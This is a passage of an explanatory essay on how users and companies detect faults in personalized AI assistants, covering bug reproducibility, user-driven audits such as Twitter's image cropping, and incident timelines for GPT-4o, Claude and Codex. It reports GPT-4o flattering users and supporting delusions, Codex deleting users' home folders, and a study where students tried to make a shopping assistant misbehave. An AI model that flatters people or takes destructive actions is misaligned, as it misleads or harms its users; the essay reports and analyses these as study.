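
Most groups had what Mackay calls a translator, a person who made simpler files to suit colleagues' work. When the project replaced its window manager (the program that controls the windows on a screen), one translator emailed his group instructions for getting the old one back. Of the 40 people who faced the change, 78% found some way to keep working as before. The others had never customized the old program, and seven of them didn't know they could go back to it.

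Sharing also spread mistakes. One manager discovered that her group's translator was handing out confusing files with errors. She told her staff to ignore his files but didn't tell him. In a separate study at a corporate laboratory, a man copied almost 100 email-sorting rules from an expert, found that they didn't suit him, and stopped using the software for months. Still, Mackay could trace particular rules from one person to the next, because they existed as text that people copied.

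The practice later moved online. Haraty, McGrenere and Bunt, in *Online Customization Sharing Ecosystems*, interviewed 20 people who had long shared their customizations for four systems.

The Athena staff could each set up their software differently, but most ended up with similar setups. People could spread an assistant's custom instructions in the same way, by pasting them into messages. An assistant's memory is harder to share because it contains personal details, such as allergies and travel plans, that would make most other people's assistants worse.

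### What developers need to fix a fault

Users who can't fix a fault themselves can report it. *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Bettenburg, Just and colleagues, 2008) surveyed experienced developers and users of three open-source projects, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and received 466 responses. Among developers who had used steps to reproduce, meaning the exact actions that lead to a failure, 83% ranked them among the three most helpful parts of a report. Stack traces, which show what a program was doing when it failed, came next at 57%. Steps to reproduce let developers see the failure, examine the program while it is failing, and check that their repair has worked.

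In the survey, 78% of users put the steps to reproduce a bug among the three things that developers need most, but 51% of those who had supplied steps said they were among the hardest things to provide. One developer wrote that "the biggest causes of delay are not wrong information, but absent information."

Few developers ranked the user's operating system (4%) or hardware (0%) among the most helpful items in a bug report. A Mozilla developer explained that most of the project's bugs occur on all platforms. Users of uniform software can leave out most details of their configuration because they seldom matter. With a personalized assistant, the configuration may be the most important part of the report, and users can see only some of it.

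Even with conventional software, developers often can't reproduce the problems users report. *Works for me! characterizing non-reproducible bug reports* (2014) collected 32,000 such cases from one industrial and five open-source databases. They make up about 17% of all bug reports, and developers later mark only about 3% of them as fixed. Some of the other 97% were probably misunderstandings rather than faults. Companies can learn about some faults without users' descriptions, for instance by pooling automatic crash reports, but a program that runs normally and gives a bad answer produces no crash report.

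### Twenty switches

A fault may be hard to reproduce because it needs several conditions at once. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) discusses software failures from several fields, including 15 years of medical device recalls. One failure occurred only when the altitude adjustment was at 0 meters and the flow was below 2.2 liters per minute. A technician who varied just one of these settings, while keeping the other at a harmless value, would not have seen the failure.

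Testers can rarely try every combination of settings, since a program with 20 on/off settings has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ configurations. But Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures in a variety of software. In a NASA database program, 67% of the failures depended on a single value, and 98% depended on three or fewer. No failure in the programs they studied needed more than six conditions. Testing every pair of input values can still miss many bugs. In a system for planning spacecraft operations that Kuhn and colleagues cite, such tests caught over 80% of two types of planning flaw, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface.

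This helps a company that tests its own software. Twenty on/off settings form 1,140 different groups of three, and each group has eight possible combinations, which makes 9,120. Each test configuration covers one combination from every group, or 1,140 in total, so a small number of well-chosen configurations can cover all 9,120.

Users who swap advice are worse off. Suppose that a fix works only if three particular settings are the same as on the computer of the person who found it. If users are evenly split on each setting, and each setting is independent of the others, the fix works for

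$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{8}$$

of them. The other seven in eight may decide that the advice was wrong.

The same arithmetic applies when someone with a fault asks friends whether they have it too. If the fault occurs only with three such settings, the chance that none of five friends has it is $(7/8)^5$, or about 51%, so all five may truthfully reply that everything is fine. Asking 35 people raises the chance of finding at least one other person with the fault to 99%, which is a reason to ask on a large forum.

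Real users don't split evenly between settings. If 90% of them keep each default, and each choice is independent of the others, a fix that depends on three defaults works for about 73% of users, while a fix that depends on three unusual settings works for one in a thousand. Real choices aren't independent either, and advice carries over better in a group like the Athena staff, who copied one another's files. Nothing comparable keeps assistants' memories alike, because each memory grows from one user's own chats, even if that user never opens the settings.

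Users who can see and change their settings can still find the cause together. Suppose two colleagues' programs differ in 20 settings, and one of these causes a fault in one program. The colleague with the fault copies ten of the other's settings. If the fault disappears, the cause is among those ten; otherwise it is among the rest. By repeatedly halving the list, they can find the cause in at most five trials.

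### When the same settings give different results

This search works only if each trial gives a clear yes or no, and with a language model it often doesn't. Suppose a setting makes a fault appear in 30% of an assistant's answers. One good answer is then weak evidence that the fault has gone. To be 95% sure, the colleagues need nine good answers in a row, because the chance of getting nine by luck with the fault still present is $0.7^9$, or about 4%. At nine tries each, the five trials could take 45 tries. If memory is on, the assistant may also store earlier tries, which would affect later ones.

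A hundred facts in an assistant's memory, each either present or absent, allow about $10^{30}$ combinations, and more if the software varies the wording. Most of these facts presumably have no effect on the answer to a given question. Kuhn and colleagues found that faults in conventional software depend on just a few conditions, but it isn't clear that this is also true of language models. Hagar's experiment on news sources showed that one remembered sentence can change an answer. It tested memories one at a time, so it doesn't show how several interact.

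In one respect, advice about assistants is easier to give than advice about menus. A tip such as "ask it to list its assumptions first" doesn't refer to a place on anyone's screen, so people can use it whatever their configuration, though it may work better for some than for others.

Making a model repeatable would help with repairs but wouldn't make it predictable. Even after Horace He got a model to repeat its answer about Richard Feynman exactly, no user could have guessed the text in advance. A model that words its answers differently each time can still be predictable enough for most purposes if its user can be confident of getting an accurate summary.

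Researchers have begun to measure how predictable AI agents are, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks using tools. Hagar cites Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who consider an agent's robustness, its predictability and the severity of its failures as well as whether it completes its tasks.

A completion rate alone can hide a large difference. Imagine two agents that each complete 80% of a set of 100 tasks. One always succeeds at the same 80 tasks and always fails at the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance of success at every task. If someone discovers that the consistent agent can book a train ticket, a friend with the same agent can rely on it. With the erratic agent, the friend's attempt will fail one time in five. For a task with a probability of success $p$, the chance that two attempts have the same outcome is

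$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Averaged over the tasks, this is 100% for the consistent agent and 68% for the erratic one.

Researchers could also use this measure to study personalization by checking how much less often outcomes match between accounts than within one account. Hannák and colleagues similarly used pairs of control accounts in their study of Google searches.

To investigate a particular fault, developers would still need something like the steps to reproduce in a bug report. Hagar's software provides a version of these for agents that a researcher controls. It starts every run in an empty workspace and ignores instruction files on the researcher's computer, which could otherwise affect the results unnoticed. It also saves the full text the model receives at each step. Another researcher can then repeat the case many times, remove one memory and count how often the fault returns. A ChatGPT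 or Gemini user who reports a bad answer can supply the question, the answer and perhaps part of the memory. Only the company can reconstruct the rest, and even Anthropic's tests at first failed to reproduce the Claude Code faults of 2026.

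## How users find model failures together

Groups of ordinary users have found faults that developers missed, even without records as complete as those Hagar's software keeps. Shen and colleagues divide this everyday algorithm auditing into four phases. Somebody notices a problem in normal use (initiation) and tells others (raising awareness). People then propose and test explanations (hypothesizing and testing), and ideally something changes (remediation). Audits can skip phases or stop early. Shen and colleagues based the phases on a close study of four cases and describe them as untested assumptions.

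### Twitter's cropped photos

Twitter used to crop photos automatically for the previews in people's feeds. A model scored each part of a photo by how likely people were to look at it, and the software centered the crop on the highest-scoring point. On September 18, 2020, a PhD student named Colin Madland tweeted that the video service Zoom had failed to recognize a Black colleague's face. He posted a picture of the two of them side by side, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He flipped the picture and got the same result.

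Users need very little in common for initiation, because only one person has to see something odd and recognize it. It helps if people differ, since each will recognize different things. Madland, for example, was already thinking about racial bias in software. Unlike an assistant's answer, which usually has only one reader, the previews were public, so people other than the poster could notice a problem. In 2019, the news site VentureBeat tweeted a picture of two women and two men, and a reader pointed out that the preview cut off both women's heads.

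To raise awareness, users need something that others can understand without knowing the finder's history, and a place to show it. People could understand Madland's picture and pass it on without technical knowledge or a bad crop of their own. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) examined 17,984 tweets from four audits, including Madland's and the Apple Card case. Users proposed explanations, gathered evidence, spread the news, added context or expressed outrage. Spreading the news and expressing outrage seemed especially important for getting a response from companies and governments. But all four cases were prominent, so the study can't show how often outrage achieves nothing.

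Testing depends most on users sharing the same system. One user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, with so much white space between them that the preview could hold only one. It showed McConnell, whichever end he was on. A further test swapped the two men's ties, in case the model was reacting to McConnell's red one, and the preview still showed him. These tests ruled out position and tie color as explanations, but not other differences between the two photos, such as brightness. Other users varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering lead at Twitter joined in to say that the software didn't use facial recognition.

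Users could test the model together because the crop depended only on the picture. Anyone could upload the McConnell image and expect the same crop, so a result that contradicted a theory counted as evidence against it, even when testers had different theories, photos and motives. If the crop had also depended on which photos each user had liked, a failed attempt to repeat a test would have been weak evidence.

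Some users were skeptical. One pointed out that a single example can't establish systematic bias, and people are presumably more likely to post shocking examples. Another ran 92 trials pairing lighter- and darker-skinned faces from a research collection. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, considered this test too small to settle the question. In 92 trials, a model with no preference would have about a 95% chance of picking the lighter face between 37 and 55 times. A model that picked the lighter face 55% of the time would average about 51, well inside that range. It would take nearly 800 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting so slight a preference.

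Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, ran a much more extensive analysis and found systematic disparities, although Twitter had said that it tested the software for bias before using it. One contributing factor was that the software chose a single highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in scores could decide who appeared. If one face scored 0.51 and another 0.50, the whole crop went to the first. Yee and colleagues also argued that statistics alone couldn't capture the harm of a demeaning crop, and recommended that Twitter stop using the model and give users more control.

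Twitter removed its image-cropping model in May 2021, about eight months after Madland's tweet. It also published the code and held a competition with rewards for finding further biases, though this relied on people with technical skills. A single fix can help many users if their problems have the same cause, even if their symptoms differ. Removing the model helped people who had complained about race or gender, as well as people who had noticed nothing. A company can likewise fix a personalized assistant for everyone if the fault is in the shared model, but if the fault comes from what the assistant has stored about one user, correcting it helps only that user.

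People who use the same system can audit it together, but they have to take an interest. The 2019 complaint about the women's heads concerned the same software as the 2020 audit, and the people who started the two audits had similarly large followings. Yet very few users joined the 2019 audit, and it had little effect. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020, but they leave the question open.

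### Private evidence on Yelp and Booking.com

Some of the evidence against the review site Yelp was private, unlike Twitter's crops, which everyone could see. From about 2011, small business owners suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. Anyone could read a business's page, but only the owner knew about Yelp's sales call and was likely to remember which reviews had been there before it. Owners used Yelp's own forums to compare experiences, and they watched what happened to their reviews after calls. Other users suggested instead that Yelp's filter hid reviews from accounts that looked fake, such as those with no profile picture and few friends. Some reviewers visited businesses and posted reviews to see whether the reviews would appear.

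The owners never proved their case, and their lawsuits failed. Pooled stories are weak evidence for this kind of claim. Suppose 10,000 owners turn down an advertising call, and 5% lose a good review within a week for unrelated reasons. Then 500 owners have an honest and alarming story, while the other 9,500 have no reason to post. To show that turning down the call made a difference, the owners would have needed to know how often reviews disappeared for businesses that Yelp hadn't called or that had bought advertising.

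Guests on the travel site Booking.com had an easier fault to prove. Some gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything and expected a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but got 2.5. The site offered them no way to talk to one another, so they tried different combinations of marks on their own and put warnings in their hotel reviews. They were right about the minimum. The case got far less publicity than Yelp's, but Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1, and Shen and colleagues think the complaints probably contributed.

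The 2.5 minimum applied to everyone, so one guest could show that it existed without anyone else's help. The business owners on Yelp suspected that their treatment depended on their own dealings with the company, and nobody can check that from a single account. Many suspicions about a personalized assistant will have the same problem, because the assistant's behavior may depend on the user's history.

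Users can recognize some faults without comparing results. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", nobody had to work out how often this happened, because it should never happen. Shen and colleagues call finding such faults instance-based auditing, as opposed to comparison-based auditing, in which users have to establish a pattern.

### Do varied people need the same system?

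The Twitter case suggests that collective scrutiny works best when varied people probe the same system. Suppose that 5% of people would recognize a particular fault if they saw it. If 20 people picked at random all see it, the chance that at least one of them recognizes it is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Now suppose their assistants differ, and only a quarter of them, chosen at random, produce the fault. The chance that at least one of the 20 people notices the fault falls to $1 - 0.9875^{20}$, or about 22%, and it takes about 80 people to bring the chance back to 64%. Variety also matters, since 20 people with the same background might all miss the fault. In practice, personalization wouldn't distribute faults at random, and it could direct a fault toward or away from the people most likely to recognize it.

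The real cases only partly support the idea. The complaint about the women's heads had little effect, although everyone could test the same software. TikTok gives each user a different feed, yet users concluded that its algorithm suppressed videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of color, and some organized to watch and comment on those videos. People can therefore act together on a personalized system, though that doesn't prove they identified the pattern correctly. None of the studies here ran a proper test, which would compare groups of varied people with groups of similar people on both uniform and personalized systems.

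### Sorting written complaints

Shen and colleagues found that users in every case they studied had trouble keeping track of one another's findings. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, addressed a similar problem for developers. Their program, Deblinder, extracts key phrases from short written descriptions of failures and places phrases with similar meanings near each other on a map, so reports that mention "frames" appear close to those that mention "rims". A developer can read the reports behind each phrase, form a hypothesis and test it.

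The researchers tried this with a model that was over 99% accurate at judging whether people in photos were wearing glasses. They paid crowdworkers to look at photos the model had got wrong and suggest why, which produced 163 reports. Ten people with experience in machine learning, eight of them PhD students, then used Deblinder to look for patterns in the reports. They identified consistent types of failure, and retraining the model on more photos of those types improved it. But the researchers had picked out the failures beforehand, so the trial didn't test whether ordinary users would notice them.

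Failure reports can also suggest false patterns, because they leave out the cases in which the model was right. Imagine that 40 of 100 reports mention clear frames. If 40% of people with glasses wear clear frames, the model may do no worse with clear frames than with others. The reporters' explanations can be wrong too. Perhaps the people with clear frames wore their glasses low on the nose, and that caused the errors. Deblinder therefore lets the developer collect new photos of people with clear frames and count the errors, or darken the frames in an existing photo and see whether the model's answer changes.

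Both checks are harder with a personalized assistant. If a user reported that the assistant ignored an allergy, the developer would need the assistant's memory of that user to find similar cases or to change one detail at a time. Cabrera and colleagues concluded from their interviews that failure reports suit only systems whose input users can understand and whose output they can see. Assistants whose memory is partly hidden from users may not qualify.

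### Forty-five students and an image generator

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to help users find and report faults in an image generator. It shows the pictures generated from two prompts side by side and lists the topics other users have examined. On the report form, users describe what they saw, why it could be harmful, and whom it could harm. In the study, 45 students at a US university spent 40 minutes auditing the image generator Stable Diffusion and could then discuss the reports online for three weeks.

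Of the students' 164 reports, 74% compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures of "Indian people", which were of much higher quality. The study had no group without the side-by-side view, so it can't show how much the view helped. It supports the idea that comparison helps people find faults, but not that the comparison has to be between users, since one student could type both prompts alone.

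Other people contributed mainly by discussing and checking the reports. Seventeen students posted 62 comments, and seven of the nine most active commenters had written only one or two reports. The researchers also asked 84 crowdworkers to assess the reports. On average, about 80% said they understood why the reporter found the output harmful, though this doesn't show that the fault would recur. A majority vote would have rejected a few reports whose harm all the researchers understood but most crowdworkers didn't, perhaps because the reporter belonged to a group with few members among the crowdworkers.

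The reports also concentrated on a few topics. The students labelled each report with the groups it affected. Race accounted for 37% of these labels and gender for 32%, even though the website pointed out neglected topics. The students all attended one university and had just heard a talk about bias in image generators, so they were not typical users. They would be less likely to spot a fault that mattered mainly to retired farmers, for example.

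Much of the students' work didn't appear in their reports. They tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, and some who submitted few reports found things that industry practitioners considered especially valuable. Twitter's users had worked unpaid. A company that pays per report still doesn't pay for the searches that find nothing. One practitioner saw this as unfair, but feared that people would only pretend to explore if the company paid for their time.

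### Dividing the work with AI

AI can take over some of this work. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. About half had the help first. The AI suggested messages to send, flagged possible failures in the replies and drafted the reports. The students decided which messages to send, what counted as a failure and what to submit.

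With an AI's help, students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average student tried 3.3 types of attack instead of 2.5. But the class as a whole covered every type of attack and failure with or without it.

The success rate may also have risen partly because the students' judgment changed, since they saw the AI's assessment before deciding what counted as a success. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical severity with AI help, compared with 14% without it. They submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

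Drafting reports with the same model could weaken collective scrutiny, which gets much of its value from people noticing different things. A hundred reports drafted by one model may look like a hundred separate observations but share that model's blind spots. Several students felt that the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one began to write messages in the same style.

Park and colleagues then showed the results to four practitioners in online commerce. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a fix, "to reproduce the same conditions". The researchers recommend saving the messages, the relevant context, and the versions of both the tested system and the AI that helped test it.

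### When the report reaches the company

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in audits. The interviewees wanted users to find problems their own teams had overlooked, but they had trouble reaching the right users, and half relied heavily on personal contacts. One US company with few Asian employees struggled to find Japanese and Korean users to judge how it labeled a sea between the two countries. Privacy and legal concerns also made it hard to ask users about their backgrounds.

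Interpreting the reports was also difficult. In most crowdsourced work, a company can discard the answers of someone who always disagrees with everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who has noticed a problem. Managers still wanted numbers, and when one researcher offered a complicated story instead of a percentage, a product manager called it "distracting and counterproductive". The same researcher couldn't get the resources to study marginalized groups without large-scale evidence, which didn't exist because the company had never considered those groups as users.

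Companies may not act even on a clear finding. Eight of the 12 interviewees said that companies prioritize some users' complaints over others. One attributed this to "yelling power" and said that researchers at a major institute would come before a single user from a community college. At another company, the business teams sometimes ignored findings from people outside the product's target audience. Since all 12 interviewees cared about the issue and most worked for large companies, users may well get less attention elsewhere.

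Six of them also worried about bad publicity, and one said that an audit report would be "extremely useful if it only goes to us". Yet publicity often makes a company act, as Li and colleagues found on Twitter. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from computer security, where experts report a flaw privately and publish it if the company hasn't fixed it by a deadline. The threat of publication is strongest when strangers can confirm the fault. Anyone on Twitter could upload the picture of McConnell and Obama to check the fault, but a personalized assistant may never give anyone else the same bad answer, and the company can truthfully reply that most users don't have the problem.

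## How long a fault goes unnoticed when users see different symptoms

Companies receive complaints about their assistants every day, some of them when nothing has changed, so they have to decide whether a given complaint points to a new fault. In August 2024, users said that Claude was getting dumber. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports that Anthropic found no widespread issues and said it had not changed the model. Users had made similar complaints that April. They may have had bad luck, harder tasks or higher expectations. A real fault takes longer to distinguish from such complaints if it looks different to different users.

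### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose users make an average of $b$ unrelated complaints a day, and a new fault adds $s$ reports a day. After $t$ days, the company has about $bt$ unrelated complaints. If these arrive independently of one another, chance moves the total up or down with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{bt}$. Say that the fault stands out once the added reports exceed three standard deviations, a rise that chance alone would produce in about one check in 740. This happens when

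$$st > 3\sqrt{bt}, \quad \text{or} \quad t > \frac{9b}{s^2}$$

If users file 25 unrelated complaints a day and the fault adds 10 reports a day, the fault goes unnoticed for 2.25 days. By then it has added 22.5 reports to a background of about 56, which has a standard deviation of 7.5.

Now suppose the same fault produces five different-looking symptoms, each with two reports a day. If each symptom has to stand out against all 25 unrelated complaints, detecting the fault takes about 56 days. If the unrelated complaints also divide evenly among the five symptoms, it takes about 11. In general, splitting a fault into $k$ symptoms multiplies the detection time by $k^2$ in the first case and by $k$ in the second. Pooling the reports by cause would bring the time back to 2.25 days.

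A fault that reaches only some users also takes longer to notice. If it reaches a quarter of users, it adds 2.5 reports a day instead of 10, and the time to notice it rises to 36 days.

These times may be too short, because complaints aren't independent. One popular post can prompt a hundred others. If this doubles the standard deviation, all the times in the model quadruple, so 2.25 days becomes 9. The times may also be too long, because engineers can read the reports, while the model only counts them. One report with exact steps to reproduce the fault may help engineers more than a hundred complaints that the assistant seems worse.

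### Faults that need an unusual configuration

Differences between users can also help to expose a fault. Suppose one configuration in 1,000 triggers it. If 5,000 people have independent configurations, the chance that at least one of them gets the fault is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

If all 5,000 shared one configuration picked at random, the chance would be 0.1%. A fault that nobody's configuration triggers does no harm yet, but the developer could later change a default and expose everyone to it. Someone with an unusual configuration can provide an early warning.

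The warning may be hard to confirm. On average, five of the 5,000 people have the fault, so if one of them asks 100 others whether they have it too, there is about a 90% chance that all 100 say no. Variety therefore makes a fault more likely to occur somewhere but harder to confirm. The benefit of variety is also smaller if most people keep the default settings. If 4,500 of the 5,000 share one configuration, the chance that anyone gets the fault falls to about 39%.

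OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, has had rare faults of very different kinds. In July 2026 it deleted some users' files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying this mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers without the usual protections. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the user's home folder. OpenAI investigated after "a handful of reports". People rarely lose their home folder for unrelated reasons, so $b$ was presumably close to zero.

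A less noticeable fault in Codex lasted for months. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the Codex user John Zachary Fitch traces it to a version released on October 1, 2025. Programs that Codex started could receive different settings from those in the user's own command line and then fall back to another way of working. Fitch says the fault produced no obvious error message and appeared only in certain setups.

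That same month, OpenAI assigned some of its best engineers full-time to complaints that Codex had gotten worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found several small causes rather than a single large one. Fitch's bug remained after the investigation. Fitch reported its cause, with a way to reproduce it, on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release, and a fix followed the next day.

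The same investigation did find a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence, although it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A sudden switch to Korean is easy to distinguish from an ordinary bad answer.

### Seven faults in three incidents

The companies' own accounts of three incidents, which cover seven faults in total, let us compare the model with real events. OpenAI described GPT-4o's flattery. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers three bugs in the systems that run Claude, and in 2026 Anthropic described three changes to Claude Code.

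| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Days | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o:** flattery | April 24, 2025 | April 29 | 5 | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| **Claude:** requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 | 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, later up to 16% |
| **Claude:** stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 | Some requests to three models |
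| **Claude:** badly chosen words | August 25, 2025 | September 4–12 | 10–18 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and probably to two other models |
| **Claude Code:** less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 | Users who kept the default |
| **Claude Code:** discarded reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| **Claude Code:** replies kept too short | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 | Users of three models |

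How long a fault lasts can differ from how long it takes to find. Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning on purpose, and users soon said that the tool felt less intelligent, so for most of the 34 days Anthropic knew about the change and kept it. The fault that made replies too short lasted only four days, but Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced that fault.

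### Flattery for everyone

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions so that it would flatter users less. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

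None of OpenAI's tests before the release measured sycophancy. Its expert testers were not specifically looking for it either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The trial with a small group of users relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also begun using these ratings in training, which it believes contributed to the problem. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

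Thumbs-up ratings helped to create and hide ChatGPT's sycophancy, and users' written complaints helped to expose it. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't tell users about it in advance. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was flattering people excessively and even supporting delusions. Such answers look wrong to other people who see them in screenshots, and in this case those people could probably get similar answers themselves. OpenAI monitored both user feedback and its own data, but didn't say in its account how much each contributed to the decision to withdraw the update.

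Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but the main cause was a new model that reached all users within two days. OpenAI could remove the fault by restoring the old model, even before it fully understood which changes had caused it.

OpenAI responded in part by promising more personalization features to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. This may help people who dislike the default, but it may also make users' experiences differ more the next time a model becomes too agreeable.

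### A mixture of bugs in Claude

The first of the 2025 Claude bugs sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer conversations. At first, this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

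The model may explain why the smaller share could go unnoticed. If reports rise in proportion to the share of bad requests and the background stays the same, a share one-twentieth as large takes 400 times as long to stand out. A fault that took 2.25 days at 16% would take 900 days at 0.8%. Negative reports jumped on August 29, but the other two bugs had started four days earlier, so it isn't clear how much of the jump came from the first bug.

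The routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. Suppose 16% of messages go wrong and each user sends 20. If every message had a separate 16% chance, about 97% of users would get at least one bad message. If each user's messages all went to the same server, 16% of users would have trouble with all 20 messages and the rest would have none. The affected users would be more likely to notice, but most friends they asked would say everything was fine.

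About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' services, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two programmers whose employers bought Claude from different companies could therefore disagree about whether it had become worse, and both be right.

The second bug inserted odd characters, such as Thai or Chinese in an English answer, or caused obvious errors in code. The third affected the step that picks the next word. To save time, Anthropic's software only approximated which words were most probable, and it sometimes dropped the most probable one. The same prompt could work on one try and fail on the next, and the bug's behavior also depended on whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there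 as a precaution.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent changes to its systems, so nobody immediately suspected the change made that day. Anthropic described the result as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

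The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that developers shared examples of weak answers on Reddit, X and YouTube in late August, and that Anthropic identified the problems only after numerous reports. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that helped it isolate the bugs. Users were less successful at finding the cause. Some suspected Anthropic of limiting quality to save computing power or of secretly replacing the model, but Anthropic says it did neither.

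The stray characters disappeared after 8 days and the routing problem after 30. This fits the model's prediction that a fault with a distinctive symptom is found sooner, but it is weak evidence. Complaints about the first bug may already have had Anthropic's engineers looking for problems when the characters appeared.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In 2026, Claude Code users again reported very different symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the symptoms depended on when people used the program and which features they relied on. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble telling the reports from normal variation in feedback. The company has not said what share of users each change affected.

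The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning comes closest to the case in the model, where a single fault has several symptoms. Some users noticed that Claude had become forgetful or was making odd choices, while others noticed that they were using up their allowance too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug also caused the faster usage, because removing earlier reasoning meant that its servers could no longer reuse work saved from previous messages. Complaints about forgetfulness and usage limits don't look like reports of the same problem.

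This bug was hard for Anthropic's employees to notice. An unrelated experiment that ran only inside the company made it harder to reproduce, and many employees used a different version of the program from the public one. Even when they tried the public version, a separate change to how Claude's reasoning was displayed hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm its cause.

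The last change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see the effect of each. One test then showed a 3% drop in performance.

Hardly any user could detect such a small drop on their own. Suppose the drop meant Claude completed 77% of tasks instead of 80%. A user would need to try about 2,900 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. User complaints gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, but Anthropic needed its own test to identify this fault.

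Some users kept enough records to measure changes. Stella Laurenzo, an executive at the chip company AMD (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*), published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the version posted online by benvanik (2026), shows that Claude read 6.6 files for every edit in early February and only 2.0 in mid-March. Claude had apparently begun to change code without first checking how the rest of the program worked.

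These records show that one heavy user can notice a decline without consulting other users, by comparing current results with past ones. Finding the cause was harder. The analysis attributed the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, replied that this update changed only what users saw on the screen. He pointed instead to the lower default and to a February 9 change that let the model set the length of its reasoning.

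Neither side's explanation fully settles the matter. The number of files read per edit was already falling in mid-February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later listed. The user had also gone from running one to three sessions at once to ten or more, on more projects, which could have affected the figures. Even with hundreds of thousands of recorded actions, it was difficult to separate the effects of Anthropic's changes from those of the user's.

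Anthropic's early responses may have discouraged some reports. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. One developer, Muratcan Koylan, said that people "make you start questioning the quality of your own work". Users who blame themselves are less likely to complain, which lowers $s$ in the model. If self-doubt halves the number of reports, the fault takes four times as long to stand out.

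Automated work can also delay reports. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that people quickly notice a drop in quality when they work with Claude directly, but that in a chain of automated tasks they may not notice it until several tasks later.

### Why GPT-4o's fault surfaced sooner

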